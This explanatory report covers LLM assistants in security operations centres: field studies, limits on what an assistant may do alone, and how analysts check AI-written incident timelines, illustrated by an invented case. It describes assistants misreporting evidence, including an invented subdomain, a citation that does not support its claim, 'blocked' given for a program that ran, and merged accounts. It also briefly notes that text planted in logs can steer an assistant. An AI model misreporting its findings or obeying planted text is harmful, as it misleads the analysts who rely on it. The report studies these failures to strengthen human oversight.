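*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire typed into GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, usually what a command did, while 22% asked for help with writing and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, which could suggest that analysts keep decisions to themselves.

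CSIRO, the Australian research agency that ran the study with eSentire, concluded in its *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) that analysts preferred evidence and context to direct answers. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers had only the text of the conversations and did not interview the analysts about their preferences.

Analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It could not reach the internet or eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. If asked "is this an attack?", it would have guessed from partial information. An assistant that searches the logs itself gives the analyst a verdict whether or not she asks for one, as in the November case.

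Analysts may also have received verdicts they had not asked for. When someone asked what a command did, GPT-4's replies often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended a next step. The 4% figure is based on how analysts phrased their questions, so it is weak evidence of how much the answers influenced them.

Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they led to better decisions. One analyst typed roughly 600 of the queries, though the ranking of the main tasks stayed the same when the researchers left that person out. The study is good evidence that early users treated a chatbot as a reference tool. We can't use it to predict how analysts will behave with an assistant that investigates, and analysts have had three years since then to form new habits.

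### What systems in use do alone

Organisations that already run such systems differ widely in what they let the assistant do without approval. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues studied, at one end of the range, is read-only.

Sophos is near the other end. Its managed service monitors the systems of more than 60,000 customers, and Bugal told PCQuest that automated functions review, resolve and close more than half of its cases. Several systems assess each case, with further analysis if confidence at an early stage is too low. A case may go to a senior analyst if it involves an unfamiliar technique, a newly discovered flaw or odd user behaviour. Some protective steps, such as stopping a suspicious program from spreading to other machines, can start before the investigation ends.

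The figure of more than half measures how much work the service completes without people, and a service could reach it while missing few attacks or many. A customer should ask how many of the closed cases an analyst later rechecked, how many of those turned out to be attacks, and whether the customer can see the records behind a closure. Bugal himself recommends closely reviewing a new system's decisions during its first 90 to 180 days. That is sensible, but the review should restart whenever the supplier changes the model, because AIDA's results depended heavily on its model.

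One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had a system in between. It used a language model to sort "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places faster than anyone could travel between them. These alerts are fairly well suited to automation because they are common, the question is narrow, and the usual harmless causes are familiar. A wrong closure would still leave an attacker signed in with a stolen password, so the SOC would need to recheck a share of these cases too.

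### Fast containment and routine approvals

The case for letting an assistant contain an attack without approval rests on speed. Slankamenac points out that an assistant can isolate a laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds, and that early detection achieves little if the response then waits for a person. Even when the entire investigation is automated, the response can be delayed if the result goes to one analyst who is away. Security chiefs in the interviews added that they have to automate because they receive so many alerts.

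This argument is strong for actions that are quick to reverse and affect one person. A rule that lets ransomware spread for an hour because nobody was free to approve isolating one laptop would be hard to defend. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept one or two wrong actions in every hundred, which someone then reverses by hand. A SOC would have to test whether its own assistant stays within that rate.

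Requiring approval for everything causes delay and may not make the work safer. An analyst with 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, assuming she does nothing else. A SOC manager in the interviews said that when a tool works well, people tend to start trusting it, and one day someone skips the review because that is easier. They skip it again, and eventually the model is making the decisions without anyone having chosen that. The log would still show an approval for every action, including those nobody reviewed.

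There is a good argument for requiring fewer approvals and giving each one real attention. Slankamenac would rather have people set the policy and approve only the important decisions. But moving an action from approval to supervision doesn't prevent inattention, because a person can stop watching the assistant as easily as she can stop reading its requests.

A SOC can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for an analyst to review each automatic step. For example, the assistant isolates a laptop at once, and an analyst has to confirm or reverse the isolation within 30 minutes. If nobody responds, the case goes to a second person. The SOC also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. The assistant might go ahead after ten minutes without a reply if the change affects an ordinary staff account, but for a server it should keep calling people, because a busy analyst's silence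 doesn't show that the change is safe.

### Enforcing the limits

Once a SOC has chosen its settings, it has to make sure the assistant can't exceed them. The easiest method is to write the limits into the assistant's instructions, but models don't always follow instructions, as the Google study showed. Slankamenac expects that an assistant instructed not to disable administrators' accounts will usually obey, but argues that this is not good enough for an important limit.

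The assistant's limits should be set in the permissions of the account it uses. If it should never delete a server, that account should be unable to delete one. If an action needs approval, the software that carries it out should require a recorded approval from a named person before starting, and the assistant should be unable to create that record. Text that an intruder has placed in the logs can influence an assistant that reads them, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

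The SOC can't choose all these settings alone, because its analysts may not know which server runs the warehouse or which account is used to print the hospital's wristbands. Slankamenac wants senior managers to name the processes the organisation must keep running, and the security team to build controls that protect them. Managers should also decide who is accountable for a wrong action. A security chief in the interviews asked whether that would be the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the supplier, and said that a customer who had lost files to ransomware would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology.

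## Presenting findings so that an analyst can check them

An assistant saves time only if checking its write-up takes less time than doing the investigation. Suppose a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand and the assistant's draft makes ten factual claims. If the analyst has to open a tool and repeat a search for each claim, at 90 seconds each, the check takes 15 minutes and saves no time. If each claim comes with the record that supports it, and reading each record takes 20 seconds, the check takes 3 minutes 20 seconds.

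If checking the assistant's output is slow, analysts will probably stop using the assistant or stop checking it. Skipped checks are worse for the SOC, and they are hard to notice because tickets still close quickly. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in which two researchers built AI tools with analysts at a multinational company. The analysts treated the output as provisional and considered, among other things, whether checking it used up the time it had saved.

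### A field study in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues designed their assistant with this problem in mind. During the 14-month study, the SOC employed 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers, who worked shifts as tier 1 analysts, first used the assistant on their own tickets, then offered it to colleagues for the last four months. Use was voluntary, and managers limited it to analysts with at least six months' experience, who were more likely to notice wrong information.

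The assistant could use only a fixed list of read-only functions, and its model ran inside the SOC. The model for most tickets was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is freely available and much smaller than the leading commercial models. The analyst could watch each search and its raw result as the investigation ran, and look them up afterwards. The draft followed the SOC's report format, with an assessment, recommendations and the evidence.

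The first version reported its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts would not rely on it, and one repeated every query by hand. Analysts always attached screenshots of VirusTotal, the SIEM and other tools to their own reports, so the researchers added software that opened the matching web page after each lookup and took a screenshot. Because the model could only write text, it could not fake a screenshot to support an invented result.

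In the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots, analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant. They ran another 105 by the end of July 2026. In the last four weeks for which the researchers give figures, the assistant handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots are the most likely reason for the increase, because the researchers saw attitudes change soon after adding them. But there was no comparison group, analysts were also getting used to the tool, and the researchers introduced a new report layout in mid-July.

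A screenshot lets an analyst confirm what a tool returned. It may also help them notice that the assistant ran the wrong search, although it can't prove that a search was the right one. In one ticket, an analyst looked at a screenshot of a search with no results and told the assistant that it had found nothing because it had searched only one type of security log. A sentence such as "no activity found in Defender" would have hidden that mistake.

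### What analysts kept from the drafts

The researchers compared the assistant's draft with the analyst's closing report on 108 tickets from six analysts. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets, so the results mostly reflect those three analysts' work.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which it reached the closing report |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 (67%) |
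| The recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts tended to use a draft nearly whole or not at all. They filed 35 drafts essentially word for word and ignored the text of 10. The median similarity between a closing report and its draft was 96.7%, although even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and device names.

On 34 tickets the analyst removed the recommended action and filed the report with no action, in most cases keeping the rest of the draft. This is good evidence that analysts did not accept everything the assistant wrote, but nearly all their changes were towards taking no action or judging an alert harmless. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, left 12 uncertain and judged 2 to be attacks. They also closed as harmless seven alerts that the assistant had called attacks. Judging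 by the published counts, they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts.

All 38 may have been right, but any attack that the assistant mistook for harmless activity would be in that group, and no independent analyst reinvestigated the tickets. Banstola and colleagues say they studied how people used the assistant, not how accurate it was.

The analysts often had a good reason to overrule the assistant. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as harmless, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university commonly set these up, and the assistant had no way to know that. But attackers use them too, including a group named in the paper's sample alert, so knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't establish who was running a particular one.

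On 26 tickets the analyst also deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain, so the next reader sees a firm verdict and can't tell there was any doubt. It would be better to replace the statement with the reason for dismissing the doubt, such as "students often run these tunnels, and this device is registered to a student".

Reuse of the text doesn't show how carefully anyone checked it. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the assistant no messages after the opening request. Reading leaves no trace in the logs, so she may have read every record on the screen or skimmed the draft and filed it. Attaching a screenshot doesn't prove she looked at it either.

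Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much, and some of the evidence supports this. Analysts refused the text-only version, overruled verdicts and caught the invented subdomain described earlier, which was the only fabricated evidence the researchers recorded. But the assistant was an unofficial research tool that analysts used at their own risk, and the researchers accept that this would make people cautious. Analysts might be less cautious with an officially approved tool. Near the end of the study, the heaviest user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," which suggests that the tool was useful but also that a habit was forming.

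### How much time the assistant saved

The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Own estimate of time by hand | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
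| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The times by hand are estimates that analysts gave in interviews before they started using the assistant. A2's saving was between about 1% and 50%, depending on which end of A2's estimated range is right. A5's median time with the assistant was more than twice A5's own estimate for a routine ticket. These figures may understate the saving because the measured times included time when an analyst was dealing with another alert or had gone home. They could also overstate it, since analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and may have chosen easy ones.

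Some time saving seems likely, and all three analysts thought there was one, but the study can't show how large it is. Times can also be shorter because of poor checking, since an analyst who files a draft after a glance will record a bigger saving than one who reads the evidence. These figures don't distinguish the two.

### When analysts rewrite the assistant's instructions

Analysts at the university could edit the system prompt, save several versions and choose one for each investigation. The prompt set the order of the searches, the conditions for abandoning a line of enquiry and the layout of the report. Midway through, the researchers added a revised standard prompt that changed only the layout.

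| Prompt | Tickets | Median similarity between draft and closing report |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard prompt | 38 | 69.8% |
| Standard prompt with a new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Prompt written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts become more comfortable trusting the output as they shape the assistant's behaviour. A draft in the analyst's preferred order is probably quicker to check, and she can add facts about the organisation that the model lacks. However, analysts reused almost as much text with the new layout alone as with personal prompts. They may simply have kept more text when it looked like something they would have written. The groups also differ in other ways, because analysts chose their own prompts and tickets.

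Unlike a change of layout, a prompt that includes an analyst's own habits also gives the assistant her blind spots, so the assistant is less likely to find something she would have missed. Some analysts in this SOC stop investigating an outside address once they have an ordinary explanation for its traffic, such as a software update service. If that habit became a standing instruction, the assistant would also stop when an attacker had disguised the traffic as an update.

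A local fact can cause the same problem. One analyst told the assistant that everything ending in the university's domain "is not malicious". The correction may have been reasonable for that ticket, but as a permanent rule it would hide an attack from a hijacked university server. With personal prompts, two analysts may also get different investigations of the same alert, and a colleague who reads the ticket later may not know why they differ.

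The effect of changing a model's instructions is hard to predict. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC to test whether AI-written response plans followed the SOC's rules. Adding the same policy text to the instructions had opposite effects on models from two providers. A separate program that checked each plan against the rules removed 466 actions that broke them, without reducing how well the plans covered the analysts' own steps.

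A SOC could sensibly let analysts change the layout freely but treat changes to the searches, stopping conditions or standing facts like changes to a detection rule. A second person would review them, and the SOC would test the new prompt on past cases before using it. Each ticket should also record the prompt version, as the university's system did in its logs.

### Four ways to explain a recommendation

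A write-up includes both evidence and an explanation of the verdict. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students with a security background. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers.

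- Confidence: a bar showed how likely the AI's verdict was to be right.
- Written reasons: two or three sentences went from an observation to a conclusion.
- "What if": a panel stated what would have changed the verdict, for example if the outside address had not been on a list of known threats. Some panels had sliders for trying other values.
- Combined: the screen showed a confidence bar, and a click opened the written reasons.

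| Measure | Confidence | Written reasons | "What if" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust in the AI (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined version led to the most accurate decisions and took little extra time. Its advantage over the two simpler kinds of explanation is statistically significant, but its advantage over "what if" explanations could be due to chance. With 96 decisions for each kind of explanation, the gap between 65% and 82% is about 16 more correct decisions. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, but gives no separate scores for novices and analysts.

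The paper doesn't report how often the AI's recommendation was wrong, which is the biggest gap in its results. If the AI was right on 85% of the alerts, a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 85%, higher than any of the four averages. A better explanation might then have raised scores just by persuading people to agree. No participant saw the alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

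Two of the measures are less useful than they sound. The trust score, which the paper calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the AI, so it doesn't show calibration, which would mean trusting the AI when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. The share of changed decisions counts every change, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

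The tasks were also very different from a real investigation, since participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert and did not search any logs. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

The "what if" format is still worth using because it can show an analyst which record to check next. In the November case, the assistant could have written that its conclusion would change if the DHCP log showed the internal address assigned to a different device at 19:22:11. A language model can be wrong about what would change its conclusion, but the analyst can check that log entry herself.

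### What one timeline entry should contain

Practitioners have a fairly clear idea of what they need from a write-up. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, many wanted both the reasoning and the sources so that they could verify an assessment. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* likewise notes that analysts often need the source information to choose a response. A timeline can meet both needs if every entry has the same six fields. The last column fills them in for the DHCP record from the November case:

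| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time in UTC, the original time if it differs, and whether it is the time of the activity or of an alert | 19:23:35 UTC on 19 November 2025 (14:23:35 Eastern in the log); time of the DHCP entry |
| Event | One action, in words no stronger than the record | The DHCP log lists the internal address against a Windows device |
| Machine and account | The identifiers in the record, and how the assistant linked them to a device or person | Device name and hardware identifier from the DHCP log; registered owner from Azure AD |
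| Record | A link to a saved copy of the exact line, with the query that found it | The DHCP line, and the search for the internal address |
| Observed or inferred | "Observed" if the record states the event; otherwise the inference and the records behind it | Observed: the entry at 19:23:35. Inferred: the same device held the address when the rule fired at 19:22:11 |
| Searched and not found | The source, search terms and period of any search that found nothing, and any relevant search that nobody ran | Not searched: earlier DHCP entries for this address, and programs running on the device |

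Unlike the original draft, the completed entry shows that the link between this device and the alert is an inference that one more search could confirm or rule out.

The time field needs both versions of the time so that the analyst can match the entry to the log. The machine and account field separates a device's registered owner from the person using it. Azure AD can show who the owner is, but someone else may have been using the device, or malware may have made the connection on its own.

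The saved copy matters because a link that reruns the search may return different results from those the assistant received. The link should also lead to the one relevant line, not the whole query result, so that the analyst doesn't have to find it herself.

"Searched and not found" is the field assistants are most likely to get wrong. "No sign of data theft" could mean the assistant searched the right log for the right week and found nothing, that the search failed, or that it never looked. The analyst can tell these apart only if the entry gives the source, the search terms and the period. One of the tools Hahn and colleagues built produced reports with a section for missing data and assumptions. Its prompt told the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing. Analysts liked the tool, but the researchers did not measure whether the instruction reduced invented details.

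A long timeline with six fields per entry would be tiring to read. The screen could show the time, the event, the machine and the word "observed" or "inferred", and the analyst could click to see the rest. If a verdict depends on an inference, the screen should show that inference without a click, because it is what the analyst most needs to check.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

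A linked record may not support the sentence that cites it, even though the link makes the sentence look reliable. In the field study, an alert fired because a Windows computer had contacted a website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to a VirusTotal page about one malware sample as background reading. In its draft, the assistant named the malware and wrote as though someone had found that sample on the computer. The sample and the page were real, but neither had any connection to this computer. The assistant also wrote in the same draft that a search for matching programs on the computer had found nothing.

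An analyst would not catch this error by checking that the citation exists. The grounding score in the timeline test by Liu and colleagues would not catch it either, because the score does not depend on how the sentence is worded. In other cases, the record supports only a weaker claim than the draft makes, as with the "confirmed" control server in the November case.

The best recent measurement of this problem comes from web research, not from security logs. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined reports that 14 models wrote with links to web pages, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on the right subject, but only 48% of the claims had support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%.

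The true share of supported claims may be higher. A language model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Their software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the sentences before it that had no link of their own, so a page could count as failing to support a sentence that the writing model had not cited it for. Log records are shorter and more uniform than web pages, so an assistant may cite them more accurately, but nobody has shown this.

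Citations got worse as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were still on topic. If the same happens with logs, analysts will need to check a long investigation more carefully than a short one, even though its list of sources looks more impressive.

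An assistant can also reach the right verdict with bad citations, so a SOC has to measure verdicts and citations separately. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes this distinction for AI-written reviews of scientific literature, and adds that the method of measuring citations needs testing too.

Software can check whether every address, time, file name and account in a sentence appears in the cited record. This would have flagged the invented subdomain in the field study but missed the malware error, because the sample's identifier was in the alert. The analyst still has to judge whether the record concerns this machine at this time, and whether it supports wording that strong. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues already distrust citations for this reason. One also warned that a model can give plausible reasons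 for a wrong answer, so an explanation may increase trust in a mistake.

### Why stated confidence needs testing

An AI assistant's verdicts marked "90% confident" may not be right 90% of the time. A SOC can test this on past cases by grouping the verdicts by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. If 72 of 100 verdicts marked 90% were correct, analysts should read the assistant's "90%" as roughly 72%.

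An assistant's stated confidence can match its accuracy even when it misses attacks. If assistant A in the earlier example had stated 99% confidence each time it called an alert harmless, that figure would have been exactly right, although A missed every attack. The SOC therefore also needs to check how confident the assistant was about the confirmed attacks it called harmless.

A single confidence figure for a whole report also combines claims of different strength. In the November case, the evidence was strong that a connection took place, weaker that the named computer made it, and weaker still that the computer was infected. An analyst could not tell from "90% confident" which of these to check. Words such as "confirmed" should be used as carefully as numbers. For example, a SOC could allow that word only when two independent records support a claim.

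In Rajhans's experiment, people made the fewest correct decisions when they saw only a confidence bar, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Until a SOC has tested its assistant's confidence percentages, it would do better to replace them in the write-up with specific reasons for doubt, such as a missing log or a conclusion that depends on a single source.

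## Checking a draft timeline and its recommended next steps

An analyst who reads a draft from top to bottom, and stops when every entry looks right, can still approve the wrong action. Her time is limited, so the order in which she checks things matters. A reasonable order has nine steps:

1. Read the alert before the draft, and note what it seems to show and what is still unknown.
2. Find the claims on which the proposed action depends.
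3. Open the records behind those claims.
4. Convert the times to UTC and check the clocks.
5. Confirm which machine and account each record names.
6. Separate what the records show from what the assistant inferred.
7. Search for events that the draft leaves out.
8. Look for a harmless explanation.
9. Decide what to do.

Nobody has tested these steps as a set. Most of them address an error that researchers have found in assistants' write-ups, but their order is a matter of judgement. The analyst's own reading comes first because she can't form an independent view once she has seen the assistant's verdict. The search for missing events comes late because it needs correct names and times.

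The full procedure is too slow to use on every alert. It suits drafts that report a real attack or recommend containment. For a routine alert that the assistant calls harmless, a SOC may have time only for the first three steps and one search for related activity.

### A draft with five mistakes

In an invented case, a food wholesaler in Munich has an assistant that can search its logs but not change anything. On 3 February 2026, when local time is one hour ahead of UTC, the security software on an office computer reports that it has blocked a program called viewer.exe. The computer, PC-114, belongs to Maria Keller, who works in purchasing. The assistant investigates and produces this timeline:

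| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Record cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:02 | An email with a link to a fake invoice reaches Keller | Mail log |
| 2 | 08:05 | Keller opens the link and enters her password | Mail log |
| 3 | 08:31 | Security software blocks viewer.exe on PC-114 | Security alert |
| 4 | 09:14 | The attacker signs in to PC-114 as Keller through the remote-access gateway, which lets staff use their office computers from home | Gateway log |
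| 5 | 09:22 | Keller's account lists other computers on the network | Windows log on PC-114 |
| 6 | 09:41 | Keller reports an unfamiliar window to the help desk | Help-desk ticket |
| 7 | 09:48 | The help desk isolates PC-114 | Security software's action log |
| 8 | 10:03 | A scan finds no malware on PC-114 | Scan report |

The assistant recommends resetting Keller's password, returning the computer to her and closing the case. The draft contains five mistakes, even though every entry cites a real record and the account is coherent.

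### Opening the records behind the recommendation

The analyst, Lena Vogt, opens the case at 10:20 UTC and spends two minutes looking only at the alert. She notes three questions: whether any part of viewer.exe ran, who was signed in at the time, and whether PC-114 has contacted other computers since.

She then opens the draft and asks whether each claim, if false, would change the recommendation. The exact time of Keller's call to the help desk makes no difference. But resetting one password and closing the case is safe only if no malicious program ran, the attacker used no other account, and the attacker reached no other computer. Finding these claims takes a minute and already reveals a weakness, because the draft doesn't mention other computers but has no entry showing that the attacker didn't reach any.

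Next she opens the records, which takes four minutes. Entry 3 cites an alert with the headline "Blocked", but the detailed record behind it has two lines:

| Time (UTC) | Activity on PC-114 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31:04 | viewer.exe starts under the account mkeller | Allowed |
| 08:31:44 | viewer.exe tries to start a second program, svchelp.exe | Blocked |

The first stage therefore ran for at least 40 seconds. The model in the Google study made the same mistake about a piece of malware. These two lines don't show what viewer.exe did during those 40 seconds, so Vogt can't rule out that it copied saved passwords.

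### Clocks, accounts and guesses

The gateway log in entry 4 doesn't give a time zone, so Vogt looks for the same sign-in in a log whose time zone she knows. The Windows log on PC-114, which uses UTC, shows the sign-in at 08:14:12, and the gateway log shows it at 09:14:10. The gateway evidently records local time, and the assistant read it as UTC. The remaining two seconds could be a clock error or the delay between connecting and signing in.

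The correction reverses the order of two events. In the draft, viewer.exe appears at 08:31 and the attacker signs in at 09:14, which suggests that the malware helped him get in. In fact, he had been signed in for 17 minutes when viewer.exe started, and he probably started it himself.

Besides time zones, *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (Chabot, Bertaux and colleagues, 2019) lists clocks that disagree and logs that record time with different precision as sources of such errors. The older FAT file system, for instance, stores times in steps of two seconds, while the newer NTFS uses steps of 100 nanoseconds. The paper represents each event as an interval with a start and an end, which can also express uncertainty about when it happened. An analyst can do this informally. If a clock could be a minute off and two events are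 20 seconds apart, she should write that their order is unknown.

When Vogt checks entry 5, she sees that the account in the record is mkeller2, not mkeller. The staff directory shows that mkeller2 belongs to Martin Keller in IT support, who has administrator rights on every office computer. The assistant had merged the two accounts. Resetting Maria Keller's password would therefore leave the attacker with the more powerful account.

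Even a correct account name doesn't show who was using the account. In their survey *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that linking a network address to a time can establish a suspect's direct involvement. That claim is too strong, because the gateway record links an outside address and a time to Maria Keller's account, yet she had nothing to do with the sign-in.

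Vogt then marks each statement in the draft as observed or inferred. Entry 2 cites the same line of the mail log as entry 1, and that line shows only that the email arrived. The company's mail system routes every link through a checking service, whose log shows no click on this link. The assistant had guessed how the attacker got in. The attacker had a working password by 08:14, but its source is unknown. Accepting the guess would have ended the search for the real source, which might also have exposed the passwords of other staff.

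The scan in entry 8 needs similar care. It found no malware, which is an observation, but the conclusion that PC-114 is safe to use again is an inference, and a doubtful one now that Vogt knows viewer.exe ran.

### The missing sign-in

None of this has answered the question about other computers. The assistant's query log shows that it searched for account names beginning with "mkeller", but only in the logs of PC-114. Vogt searches the sign-in logs of all the company's computers for both accounts and for any connection from PC-114, starting before 08:14. After four minutes she has this record from a computer in the shipping office:

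| Time (UTC) | Computer | Account | Signed in from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:33:20 | PC-207 | mkeller2 | PC-114 |

An analyst who had corrected all eight entries would still not have known about PC-207. The timeline tests suggest that this kind of omission is likely, since the models were worst at detecting movement between machines. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) recommend looking for signs of an incident on other potential targets as well as the known ones. They warn that skipping this search, or doing it superficially, could let an attack continue on those machines indefinitely.

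There could still be a harmless explanation, because Martin Keller works in IT support and might list computers and sign in to one of them on an ordinary day. Vogt phones him because an attacker who controls his account could read a chat message or an email. He says he has not used either computer that day, and there is no support ticket for PC-207. If he had been repairing PC-207, neither mkeller2 event would have been part of the attack, and Vogt would have gone back to containing only PC-114.

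### How the corrections change the recommendation

The corrected timeline still has eight entries, because the guess disappears and the missing sign-in replaces it:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | An email with a link to a fake invoice reaches Maria Keller, with no recorded click on the link | Guess about her password removed |
| 08:14 | Someone at an outside address signs in to PC-114 with Maria Keller's password | Time corrected, so this now comes before viewer.exe |
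| 08:31 | viewer.exe runs for at least 40 seconds, and security software blocks a second program | "Blocked" corrected |
| 09:22 | Martin Keller's account lists other computers from PC-114 | Account corrected |
| 09:33 | Martin Keller's account signs in to PC-207 from PC-114 | Added |
| 09:41 | Maria Keller reports an unfamiliar window | None |
| 09:48 | The help desk isolates PC-114 | None |
| 10:03 | A scan of PC-114 finds no malware | None |

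Vogt isolates PC-207 and keeps PC-114 isolated. Isolating PC-114 at 09:48 cut its connection to PC-207, but anything the attacker had installed on PC-207 in the previous 15 minutes could still be running. She also asks for approval to disable Martin Keller's administrator account, resets both accounts' passwords, ends their open sessions and passes the case to tier 2. Resetting Maria Keller's password was good advice, but a SOC following the draft would have stopped there.

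The mistakes had different consequences. Correcting the clock alone would have improved the description of the attack but left the recommendation unchanged. Correcting the word "blocked" would have kept PC-114 out of use, and correcting the user account would have added a second password reset. Adding the missing sign-in was the only correction that would have brought in PC-207.

### Time spent, and when to start again

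These times are as invented as the case, but they show where the effort might go:

| Work | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the alert and note the open questions | 2 |
| Find the claims on which the action depends | 1 |
| Open their records | 4 |
| Check the clocks | 2 |
| Confirm machines and accounts | 2 |
| Separate observation from inference | 2 |
| Search for missing events | 4 |
| Look for a harmless explanation | 3 |
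| Decide | 1 |
| Check the remaining entries and correct the text | 8 |
| Total | 29 |

If Vogt had built the timeline herself at three minutes an entry, it would have taken her 24 minutes. She would still have needed 10 minutes to read the alert, search for other activity, look for a harmless explanation and decide. The whole job would then have taken 34 minutes, so the draft saved her five.

She spent 19 of the 29 minutes on the draft. She took one minute to find the important claims, eight to check the entries at a minute each, and ten to correct four wrong entries at two and a half minutes each. At those rates, repairing the draft takes as long as building a new timeline if six of the eight entries are wrong, and longer if seven are.

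The number of mistakes is a poor guide to whether to repair a draft or start again, though, because one early mistake can make everything after it useless. If the assistant had taken the wrong computer from the DHCP log, every later search would have concerned that computer, and Vogt would have had nothing worth repairing. She should start again if the assistant used the wrong machine, account or period for its first searches. The old query log may still save her time, because it shows which logs exist and how to search them.

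Rewriting becomes worthwhile sooner for a short summary. Once an analyst has read the records and found a serious error, writing a few sentences of her own probably takes no longer than correcting the assistant's.

### Acting before the check is complete

Vogt finds the PC-207 sign-in 17 minutes into the review, at 10:37. Phoning Martin Keller takes another three minutes, and he might not have answered. Isolation is easy to reverse, so she should isolate PC-207 first and phone afterwards. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools automatically move a compromised computer to an isolated network, but they also recommend that staff be able to choose and carry out containment themselves.

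If she had only five minutes, she could spend one finding the important claims, two opening the record behind the most important one, and two searching for connections from PC-114 to other computers. That search would find PC-207 even if she did not notice that the assistant had merged two accounts. The clock error and the guess about the email would stay in the draft for the time being, but neither affects whether to isolate PC-207.

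A partial check is a much weaker reason to close a case than to isolate a machine. Vogt needs one good record that points to PC-207 to isolate it, but to close the case she needs to know that the attacker went nowhere else. A hurried analyst will probably not have searched for that. If she has no time to search, the case should stay open.

She also has to record what she has not checked, in words that someone else could act on. Her note might read, "I isolated PC-207 at 10:37 UTC because Martin Keller's account signed in to it from PC-114 at 09:33. I have not yet checked whether he signed in himself. Lena Vogt will phone him by 10:45 and release the computer if he did." Unlike "pending review", this note gives the evidence, what is still uncertain, who will check it and by when.

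Unfinished checks are easy to forget once the urgent work is over. The ticket software can keep a case open until every item is checked, and list the unchecked items for the next shift. Containment also needs an end date. Nelson and colleagues advise considering how long a measure should last, and give examples of an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one for up to two weeks, and a permanent solution.

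### Sign-off and the case file

The final report should name the person who checked it and made the decision, in this case Vogt. If a manager approved disabling the administrator account, the report should name the manager beside that action. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider appointing a lead for each incident, and note that most incident-response policies state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

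A signature is more useful with a statement of what the signer did. "Reviewed by L. Vogt" could mean that she read every record or that she glanced at the summary. The next analyst can see where to continue if she writes, "I opened the records for all eight entries and searched all sign-ins by both accounts from 08:00 to 10:35; nobody has yet examined the memory of PC-114." If the SOC gave her two minutes for the review, the file should include that too, because otherwise she will be held responsible for a check she had no time to make.

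The finished report is not enough to reconstruct the review. A SOC should also keep:

| Item | What it should include | What it would show in the Keller case |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant's unedited text, with the versions of the model and its instructions | The assistant recommended closing the case |
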